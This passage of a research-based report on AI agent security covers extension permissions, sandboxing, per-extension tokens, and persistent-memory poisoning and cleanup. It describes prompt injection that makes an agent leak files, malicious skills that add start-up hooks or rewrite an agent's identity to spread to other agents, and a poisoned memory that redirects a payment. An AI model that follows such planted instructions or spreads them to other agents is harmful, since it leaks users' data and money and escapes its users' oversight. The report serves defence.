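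The intruder had searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. Cancelling the tokens ended Drift's access but left those passwords and keys usable. Larsen and colleagues therefore told customers to search their own records for such secrets and replace any they found. They also recommended shorter session limits in Salesforce. The intruder had deleted some traces of the exports, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still investigate what data had left their accounts.

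The email tokens did less damage partly because they worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift. The intruder could not use them to read a colleague's mail at the same company.

The other case involved an AI agent more directly. In June 2025, Context.ai released an office product whose agents could act in users' other applications. The company's *Security Update* (2026) states that at least one employee of Vercel, the web-hosting company that runs skills.sh, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud servers, informed one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen users' tokens before the shutdown.

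According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. There, the intruder could read the environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that often include passwords and keys.

Vercel published its first notice on 19 April. Over the next few days, it identified a small number of additional compromised accounts and confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that the intruder had not altered its software packages. It closed the incident on 16 October. It advised customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting a project, because a stolen database password still works after the project is deleted.

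Context.ai also says that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. Context.ai has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the point is useful to any employer. If an administrator restricts which outside applications staff can connect, the employer doesn't have to rely on each employee to refuse.

### Declared permissions

Controls on an extension's reach work best when the extension first declares what it needs. The host can then refuse everything else, as phones do with apps. If pdf-processing declared that it needed only the PDF files the user selected, the host could refuse any request it made to send mail.

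However, hardly any skill makes such a declaration. Only 450 of the 153,986 signs of privileged capabilities that Xiong and Zhang detected on ClawHub came from declared fields. Their detector searched the text only if it found nothing in those fields, so it did not miss declarations by matching text first. Even if each of the 450 came from a different skill, only 0.7% of the readable skills declared a capability the detector recognised, though some authors may have used field names it did not cover.

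If a host treats a missing declaration as "no permissions", most existing skills that run commands or use the network will stop working, but if it treats one as "no limits", it will restrict almost nothing. A registry could gradually solve this problem by requiring declarations for new versions, but authors would have to do extra work, and some would abandon their skills.

Declarations can also be wrong. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) distinguishes permission inflation, where a skill asks for more than its task requires, from permission deception, where it declares less than it uses. A host that enforces declarations will stop undeclared actions but will grant an inflated request if the user approves it. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had undocumented high-risk operations.

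Limits are also harder to enforce on a skill's written instructions than on its code. The host can trace a script to its skill because the host starts the script. But if the model has read the instructions of three skills and then issues a request to send an email, nothing in that request reliably identifies which skill prompted it. The host can avoid this problem by running each skill in a separate session with its own tools, but this takes more computation and makes it harder for the skills to work together.

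### Isolating files and the network

A sandbox enforces limits even when the declaration is missing or false. For pdf-processing, it could restrict the script to one folder of PDFs and block network access. The script could then damage those PDFs but could not read the user's passwords or upload anything.

The main drawback is that useful functions stop working. Without network access, pdf-processing could no longer download PDFs, so someone would have to permit certain addresses or fetch the files separately. CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* argues that users often turn off a sandbox that is awkward or keeps asking for confirmation. CertiK is a security company that sells its own skill scanner.

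OpenClaw's sandbox is optional. According to its documentation, users decide separately where the sandbox runs, which tools are permitted, and whether commands can run outside the sandbox. A user who makes only one of these decisions may assume that it covers all three.

Even in a well-configured sandbox, a skill can misuse any service the sandbox allows. If the agent can connect to a file-sharing site for the user's work, the skill may be able to upload private files there. Limiting such misuse requires restricting the account itself.

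### Separate credentials for each extension

When several extensions share one token, each gets permissions that only the others need. If extension *i* needs the set of actions *N*<sub>*i*</sub>, a token shared by *k* extensions must cover

*N*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *N*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *N*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Suppose one extension summarises incoming mail and another sends a newsletter. If they share a token, both can read and send mail. Giving each its own token, with only the permissions it needs, prevents the newsletter extension from reading the user's mail and the summariser from emailing what it reads to anyone. Separate tokens also simplify the clean-up, since the service's log can record which token made a request, and the user can cancel one token without disconnecting everything else.

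Limiting access this way takes more setup. Twenty extensions that each used three services would require 60 approvals, and short-lived credentials would need regular renewal. Many users would prefer one "Allow All" button. An employer can automate much of the work, but private users depend on the host's maker to do it.

Services also don't always offer scopes as narrow as the task. A user may want an extension to email only one client, but the provider offers only permission to email anyone. A program between the agent and the provider can enforce the narrower rule, but it then holds the token with the broader permission and needs protection itself.

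Giving each extension its own token doesn't limit its access if it can read the other extensions' tokens too. On a computer without a sandbox, an extension's script may be able to open the file where the host stores the tokens and copy all of them, so extensions have to be isolated first. If the host can attach a token to approved requests on the script's behalf, the script shouldn't receive even its own token.

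An access token that expires in an hour is useless to a thief the next day, unless the thief also has the refresh token, as the Drift intruder did. A short expiry also gives little protection against an extension that does harm while the user is running it, since a few seconds can be enough to copy a mailbox's most recent messages.

### Asking the user before an action

Before an action with serious consequences, the host can ask the user to approve the exact request, including the recipient, the attachments and any payment. The host should take these details from the request itself, because a summary written by the model may repeat a skill's description of an upload as a "backup".

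Asking the user to confirm an action can catch misuse that a token's scopes allow. For example, a confirmation prompt listing every address would have given the user a chance to notice the hidden second recipient in AgentTrap's status email.

Users have limited attention. An agent that asks for approval 50 times a working day will ask about 12,000 times a year. If three of those requests are harmful, the user will see about 4,000 harmless ones for every harmful one, and will probably start approving requests by habit. There are also some requests the user can't judge, such as a long command that mixes ordinary setup with a download.

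It makes sense to reserve prompts for actions that are hard to reverse or that send data to someone new. For other actions, a delay may work better than a prompt. If the host holds each outgoing email for five minutes, the user can cancel a mistake without approving every message, but only if they check the queue.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

These controls apply to one extension or one action at a time, so they can miss extensions that each pass review but are dangerous together. An outsider who has published no extension can exploit such a combination. Suppose one extension reads mail, another posts files to a public website, and neither contains anything malicious for a reviewer to find. A stranger emails the user instructions to publish the latest contract, and the agent follows them, using the first extension to fetch the contract and the second to post it.

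Badhe and Tiwari call this unsafe composition. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of extensions. Twenty extensions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Checking every pair would take about 32 hours at ten minutes each. A registry could not check every pair, since the 65,175 ClawHub listings from June form about 2.1 billion.

SkillProbe, an auditing system built by Guo and colleagues, avoids examining every pair. It first checks each skill for malicious patterns and compares what its documentation declares with what its code does. It then looks for dangerous combinations as follows:

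1. Fixed rules and a language model label what the skill can pass on, such as private data or unchecked text from outside.
2. They also label the sensitive things the skill can do with what it receives, such as running commands or sending data to an outside address.
3. Nine rules define which outputs are dangerous with which uses. For example, private data combined with an outside connection creates a risk of data theft.
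4. A language model simulates the possible attacks, and must cite a passage from the skill's code or documentation for each problem it reports.

SkillProbe labels each skill only once, so its work grows with the number of skills multiplied by the number of rules. It can miss combinations that none of its nine rules describes, and behaviour in disguised code or remote services that it cannot inspect.

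Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most-downloaded ClawHub skills in March 2026. It approved 9.9% without findings and 59.8% with minor ones, and marked 30.4% as "conditional", its label for skills with low-risk discrepancies or findings that need a person's review. It rejected none. The researchers' headline was that over 90% failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes many skills that SkillProbe approved.

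The results on combinations also need careful interpretation. SkillProbe found that 499 skills, about one in five, had at least one risk link, and it mapped 75,373 connections between them. Of these, 32,328 involved data theft and 28,441 involved "fact poisoning", in which misleading content ends up in something the agent keeps.

A connection in this network means that two skills share a type of risk. It doesn't mean that anyone ran them together and observed harm, or even that one could pass data to the other. The large total follows mostly from this definition. For example, 239 skills with the same label would be enough to produce all 28,441 fact-poisoning connections, because that is exactly how many pairs they can form. The count of 499 skills is more informative, as a rough estimate of how many popular skills should be reviewed together with whatever else the user has installed.

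Even that count depends on the model used. SkillProbe ran its large audit with the model Nex-N1. In a comparison on the 20 most-downloaded skills, Nex-N1 approved 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 55%. SkillProbe did not measure error rates on skills with known labels, so it is unclear which model was more accurate.

There is stronger evidence that combinations of tools can cause harm in practice. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks built from individually harmless tools succeeded more than 90% of the time.

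A host that checked the whole installed set could warn the user when a new extension completes a dangerous pair. However, about four in a random selection of 20 of these popular skills would have a risk link, so such warnings could become routine. Separating tasks may be more practical. A session that reads mail could run without any tool for posting files, and the user could start another session to publish something.

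### Containment or screening

CertiK argues that a platform should assume some dangerous skills will pass review and concentrate on limiting the damage. It recommends sandboxing third-party skills by default and enforcing permissions for each one. It points out that Apple reviews App Store apps and also uses the phone's operating system to restrict what each app can do.

CertiK tested ClawHub's screening with a skill that contained a deliberate flaw. ClawHub's own review rated the skill suspicious, but ClawHub made it available before VirusTotal had finished its check, and it installed without a meaningful warning. The flaw then let CertiK run commands on the test computer. ClawHub had treated an unfinished check almost like a pass, which a registry can fix by waiting for the check to finish. CertiK's broader argument doesn't depend on this error, because the scanner tests described earlier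 show that finished checks also miss attacks.

The case for screening is that it can stop an attack before anyone installs the skill and protects people who never set up a sandbox. Guo and colleagues add that many runtime defences act only after the agent has issued a harmful call. CertiK accepts that screening catches crude attacks and draws attention to skills worth investigating. ClawHub's instructions to its reviewing model describe the job as finding inconsistencies between a skill's purpose and its behaviour, and state that "benign" does not mean "safe".

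Sandboxing and screening catch different things. A sandbox can stop password-stealing malware that no scanner recognises, even if the malware arrives through a web page that changed after the review. Screening can catch a skill such as money-radar, which quietly sent users to affiliate links. A sandbox would have allowed this, because the skill only needed to fetch a list and give advice.

Shared credentials are difficult to control through screening or sandboxing. Suppose a mail summariser and a newsletter extension use the same token, which allows both reading and sending. Screening may correctly approve both extensions based on what they normally do, and a sandbox may correctly let both contact the mail provider. If a later update makes the newsletter extension copy the inbox, the provider will accept its requests because the token allows reading. Reviewing the update might catch the change,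 but giving the newsletter extension its own send-only token would prevent the copying even if the review missed it.

Actions that are permitted but unwanted are even harder to prevent. Suppose the user wants an extension to send a contract to a client, and it also sends a copy to someone else. The extension needs permission to send mail, so narrowing its token to that scope doesn't help. Screening can catch the extra recipient if the address is written in the extension's files, but not if it first appears in an email that the agent reads during the task.

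In that case, the remaining protection is either a rule that fixes the recipient before the task starts or a user who reads the confirmation prompt. If neither is reliable, the user can withhold permission to send, so that the agent can only prepare drafts. Opening and sending each draft takes the user a few seconds, but it makes it harder to approve a recipient without looking.

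## Checking and cleaning an agent's persistent memory

An extension can affect an agent even after the user has removed it, through the agent's persistent memory. This memory is text or settings that the agent stores in one session and loads in later ones, such as a user's preference for tables as spreadsheets or a project's new deadline. If an extension gets something false or harmful into that memory, which researchers call memory poisoning, deleting the extension's files leaves the entry in place.

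### Where agents keep memory

| Form | Time of writing | Time of loading | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and preferences, such as "prefers short emails" | During a session, when the model calls a memory tool, or afterwards, when a separate program extracts facts from the conversation | Every session in some assistants; in others, only when a note seems relevant | Often a list in the settings |
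| Identity and instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | Whenever the user, the agent or a script edits the file | Usually at the start of each session | An ordinary text file, if the user thinks to open it |
| Searchable stores, which hold many entries in a database | Usually after a session, often in rewritten form | When a search matches an entry to the user's request | Very little without a database tool |
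| Start-up hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically | When the user, the agent or a script edits the host's settings | At the start of every session | A line in a settings file |

These forms overlap, and the same content can end up in any of them. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted the same rule in four memory systems. Under the rule, a homeowner's agent would share the status of household devices, including details about locks and cameras, with an after-sales group without asking. OpenClaw's own memory stored it as "Rule 6" in a text file called MEMORY.md. Mem0, a memory product, stored it as a database row with a list of 1,536 numbers that lets a search find it by meaning. A third system, a version of Mem0, also linked the row to names and topics, and a fourth, A-MEM, wrote a note with keywords and tags. In all four, the agent later found the rule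 and sent the information. The homeowner could have found Rule 6 by opening a file, but would have needed a database search to find the other three copies.

### Influence after removal

Without memory, an extension that is no longer installed can't influence a new session, apart from any damage it has already done. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, express what memory changes in two formulas. *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is the memory after session *t*, *τ*<sub>*t*</sub> is everything that happened in that session, and *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the user's request:

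*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U*(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *τ*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *ρ*(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*U* is whatever the memory system does to update itself, and *ρ* is the search that selects the memories *c*<sub>*t*</sub> the model receives with the request. Each version of the memory builds on the previous one, so session 20 can depend on something that happened in session 1. Uninstalling an extension after session 3 keeps it out of later sessions but doesn't change *M*<sub>3</sub>.

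The usual guarantee that a removed extension can do no further harm therefore holds only if nothing the extension put into memory remains. The skill life cycle described by Badhe and Tiwari runs from authoring to later updates and has no stage for removal. Persistent memory also makes safety tests harder to apply to other people's agents. Zhuang and colleagues point out that two users with the same model and host may get different results because their memories and local instruction files differ.

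### Skills that left something behind

*MalSkillBench* includes 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, at least three of which tried to make lasting changes to the agent. A skill called project-init added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings. Every new session then fetched and ran code from an outside server, even if the user never used the skill again. The server's owner could change that code at any time.

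The other two, moltbookagent and publish-dist, rewrote the agent's description of itself. They replaced its purpose with serving a named stranger's project, and directed it to collect other agents' standing instructions and spread the project to those agents.

The researchers class 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) as attacks on the agent's goals, identity or instructions, but not all 12 leave changes behind. The percentage is also a poor measure of how common such attacks are, because two accounts published 81% of the collection. *ClawdPwned*, an audit from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, classes 49 of 2,556 OpenClaw skills as likely to be malicious. One of them, wake-up-skill, poisoned the agent's memory by adding content controlled by an attacker.

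### How long poisoned entries last

A poisoned entry does harm only if the agent stores it, later retrieves it and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately on six models. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, and tested whether the assistant would store a false "memory" about its user. They then placed false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the document.

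Attempts to make the model store a memory meant to change the agent's actions had success rates that ranged from 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% on GPT-5.4. The memory system retrieved the false entry 94% to 98% of the time for later user requests on a related subject, and 13% to 18% of the time for unrelated ones. Once an agent had the entry, it acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. A poisoned agent can therefore behave normally for weeks until the user raises a related subject.

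The researchers tuned these attacks over many rounds, so the rates apply to a skilled attacker. They also repeated a sample of their successful attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 worked on each.

MemoryDojo followed poisoned entries over more sessions. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of ordinary tasks, some of them 60 sessions long. In the first session, they usually added one harmful instruction to something the agent read, and did not intervene again. They tested five memory systems, first with a plain instruction and then with a version a language model had revised for each system. The table gives results for the revised instruction, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and tasks of a single type, such as banking.

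| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent received the instruction | Later tasks in which it carried it out | Sequences with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The plain instruction succeeded in 8% to 21% of later tasks. In longer sequences that mixed several types of task, the effect faded in four of the systems. In Letta it stayed at around 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta loads a core set of memories every time.

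An agent with a long history was harder to influence. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But the small risks added up over a sequence of tasks, and with Memora the instruction still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

The instruction also spread, because when an agent acted on it, the memory system stored a record of that session as a new entry with the same harmful content. With the revised instruction, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals included at least one such copy, depending on the system. Deleting only the original entry would have left those copies in place.

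In both experiments the harmful text came from something the agent read during a task, not from an installed skill. An installed skill may get harmful text into memory more easily, because the agent is already set up to follow the skill's instructions, but neither experiment measured this.

### A false bank account over 20 days

Suppose a small firm's agent can make payments through a connected account, and the firm installs a malicious copy of pdf-processing.

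- **Day 1.** The user asks for the table in a supplier's invoice. The agent returns the correct table but also follows the skill's instruction to store a false bank account number for the supplier.
- **Day 3.** The user no longer needs the skill and removes it.
- **Day 10.** The memory system tidies up its entries. It merges the false number with the supplier's real contact details and payment terms.
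- **Day 20.** The user asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent retrieves the merged entry and sends the money to the false account.

The usual checks would have had this evidence:

| Check | Day 1 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the skill's files | The harmful instruction, if the files contain it; nothing if it comes from an outside web page | No skill to review |
| Monitor that starts afresh each session | An ordinary memory entry, with no payment or outgoing message | A memory search, then a payment that the user requested |
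| Payment service | Nothing | A valid access token, a permitted amount and an unfamiliar account number |

No single check covers both the cause and the effect. The monitor could connect them if it kept a record between sessions and enforced a rule such as "never pay an account number that came only from a session with a third-party extension". But on day 20 the monitor would still need information about where the number came from, and the merge on day 10 may have erased it.

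The payment service has the best chance of stopping the payment, because it can delay the first transfer to a new account or compare the account holder's name with the supplier's. A confirmation prompt helps only if the user compares the account number with a reliable copy. It would be safer for the agent to always take bank details from the firm's accounting records instead of its memory, because the false entry could then stay in memory without redirecting a payment.

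### Controls on what enters memory

The host can record the origin of every entry, including the date, the session, the hash of each extension in use, and the documents and web pages the agent had read. The host should write this record itself, because a skill that can influence the content of an entry could also influence a label the model writes. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for agent memory with a field for each entry's source. Its software works with five storage systems, but only two have a dedicated place for that field. The other three keep it among general tags or notes.

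Restricting write access to memory also helps. Pdf-processing doesn't need to save anything, so the host could let it read memory but not write to it. The host often can't tell which skill prompted a note, so it is simpler to run unfamiliar skills in a session that saves no memories, even through a separate program that extracts them afterwards. The agent would then also forget any real preferences the user mentioned in that session. Instruction files and start-up settings should be read-only for anything a skill runs, which would have blocked project-init's hook.

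Some memory entries should need the user's approval before they take effect. In *memorywire*, a new entry can wait in a queue until a person approves it, rejects it or merges it with an existing one. The queue's web page requires no login unless an administrator sets one up, so an agent on the same computer might be able to approve its own entries. To keep approval requests rare, the host could ask only about lasting instructions and about details that direct money, messages or access, such as a supplier's account number. A formatting preference such as "Prefers tables as spreadsheets" can take effect without approval.

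Telling the model not to store anything suspicious is less reliable. Pulipaka and colleagues tested standing instructions of this kind and got the storage rate close to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Kimi K2.6, the instructions cut the rate to 6.2% for false memories about preferences and beliefs, but it rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the instructions.

Finally, the host can save a complete copy of the memory, called a snapshot, before each installation. The snapshot must cover all four forms of memory, including start-up hooks, and the agent must not be able to change it.

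### How origin labels get lost

Memory systems regularly summarise and merge entries to save space. The supplier's merged entry has at least two origins, the malicious skill and a real invoice. If the system keeps only the invoice's label, or labels the entry "summary of 10 January", a later search for everything that came from the skill will miss it.

A memory system can lose an entry's labels even without an attacker. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system whose merging step rebuilt each entry's labels from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any others, including one that another team relied on. The developers now run an automatic test that fails if merging loses the records of what supports an entry.

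Agents without a memory feature have a related problem. In a long session, the host compresses earlier text into a summary to fit the model's context window. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that this step inherently loses track of where text came from, because the summariser has to process all of it together, whether it came from the user or a stranger. With a memory manager, the host can at least run a check when the manager decides what to store.

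One cautious approach is to give a merged entry every label that its sources had. If *O*(*e*) is the set of origins of entry *e*, an entry *e* built from *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>*n*</sub> gets

*O*(*e*) = *O*(*e*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ *O*(*e*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*e*<sub>*n*</sub>).

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called LinEra that goes further and records as a source everything the writing program could read. This avoids missed links, but the labels soon spread to almost everything. Suppose 2% of entries come from a bad extension and the system merges entries at random in groups of ten. About 18% of the summaries will have the extension's label. If the system then merges the summaries in groups of ten, the share rises to about 87%, and deleting everything with the label would erase most of the memory.

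More precise records avoid this. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that every source remains recoverable if each stored statement cites the specific fact behind it and the system keeps the original observations. In the supplier's entry, the account number would point to the session on day 1 and the payment terms to the real invoice, so the user could delete the number and keep the rest. The proof covers only where a statement came from, not whether it is true, and the stored originals take up space and contain private data that the user may want to delete.

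### Restoring a snapshot or deleting selected entries

Suppose the supplier complains on day 20 that no money has arrived, and the firm traces the false number to the skill. The firm could restore the snapshot from before day 1. This would remove every copy of the false number if the snapshot covers every place the agent stores things, but it would also lose about 20 days of legitimate memory. A snapshot from day 3, when the user removed the skill, would not help because it already contains the false number.

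The firm could instead delete only the entries that came from the skill. This keeps the other memories but depends on complete origin records. For example, the merged entry from day 10 must have both of its origin labels. The agent may also have stored an entry on day 20 recording the payment and the account number. The skill was absent from that session, so a search by extension finds this entry only if the records link it to the entry that the agent relied on.

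The developers of *memorywire* built a test called PurgeBench to compare recovery methods. They put 30 harmful entries of five kinds into a memory store, applied each method and calculated a score:

score = [2*ER* × *UR* / (*ER* + *UR*)] × *RR*

*ER* is the share of harmful entries removed, *UR* is the share of useful memory kept, and *RR* measures whether the harmful content stays out of memory afterwards. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods. A detector that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because plausible false facts look like true ones.

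Every automatic method that kept useful memory failed completely on harmful instructions embedded in a true entry from a trusted source, because deleting the instruction also removed the true information around it. The supplier's merged entry has the same problem. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review. This was a small test that developers ran on their own software. Sources were correctly labelled from the start, so results may be worse on a store where merging has damaged the labels.

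Asking an agent to clean its own memory can remove harmful content, but the agent may also lose good memories. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of host, memory system and model. Harmful content entered memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the intended harm. They then asked each poisoned agent in general terms to clean up its memory, without telling it what was wrong. On average, agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1% of cases.

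Success depended heavily on the combination of model, memory system and host. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the agent cleaned up correctly in 93% of cases on OpenClaw but only 24% on another host, Hermes. These figures come from single runs, and a language model that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time judged most of the results. Cleanup would probably work better if the user could name the false account number instead of making a general request.

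A third choice is to restore the old snapshot, check the entries added since it was taken, and add back the legitimate ones. This doesn't require reliable origin labels, although the reviewer still has to recognise a false entry. If the firm's agent stored 15 entries a day, there would be 300 to check, which would take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each. That seems well worth the time for an agent that handles payments. For an agent that only remembers writing preferences, it would be easier to restore the snapshot and let the user state those preferences again.

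Some systems also keep earlier versions of individual entries. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores whole snapshots and contrasts this approach with Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, which can return a single entry to an earlier version. If the false number had overwritten a correct one, restoring that entry would bring back the correct number without affecting other memories, but it would not remove copies of the false number elsewhere.

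None of these methods returns the money, so the firm has to contact its bank. It should also check whether the agent made other payments using the false number. That check is easier if the host records which memories the agent used for each action.

### What a claim of successful removal would have to show

An agent's claim to have deleted an entry is not evidence that the entry is gone. Chen and colleagues ignored such claims in their tests and examined the memory itself. Someone who claims to have removed an extension's influence should list every place they checked, including summaries, search indexes, instruction files and start-up hooks. They can check files and hooks by comparing hashes with the pre-installation snapshot. In a searchable store, they need to look for the harmful content in its original and reworded forms, and list any entries whose origin they couldn't establish.

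Deleting information from an agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent can sometimes rebuild it from what remains. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested models whose memory no longer held the full information but still held its parts and a rule for combining them. The models recovered the exact information in roughly 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and test set. Using complete origin records to delete everything derived from the information reduced recovery to zero.

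Supporting the claim also requires testing the agent's behaviour. *MemPoison* (2026) deletes a harmful entry from the store, repeats the search and has the agent respond again. A tester could open a new session with a dummy payment account and ask the agent to pay an invoice from the supplier. The request has to involve the supplier because unrelated requests rarely retrieve a poisoned entry.

A few clean tests are weak evidence that the cleanup worked. If the remaining influence affected 15% of tasks, as it did in Letta after more than 30 sessions, ten independent tests would all come out clean about 20% of the time. With 30 tests, that chance falls below 1%. Some of the tests should run after the memory system next merges its entries, because a missed copy could bring the false number back.

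The claim should also cover whether the cleaning removed or damaged legitimate memories. Testing the agent on a sample of these, such as the supplier's payment terms and the user's preferences, would show whether it still remembers them.
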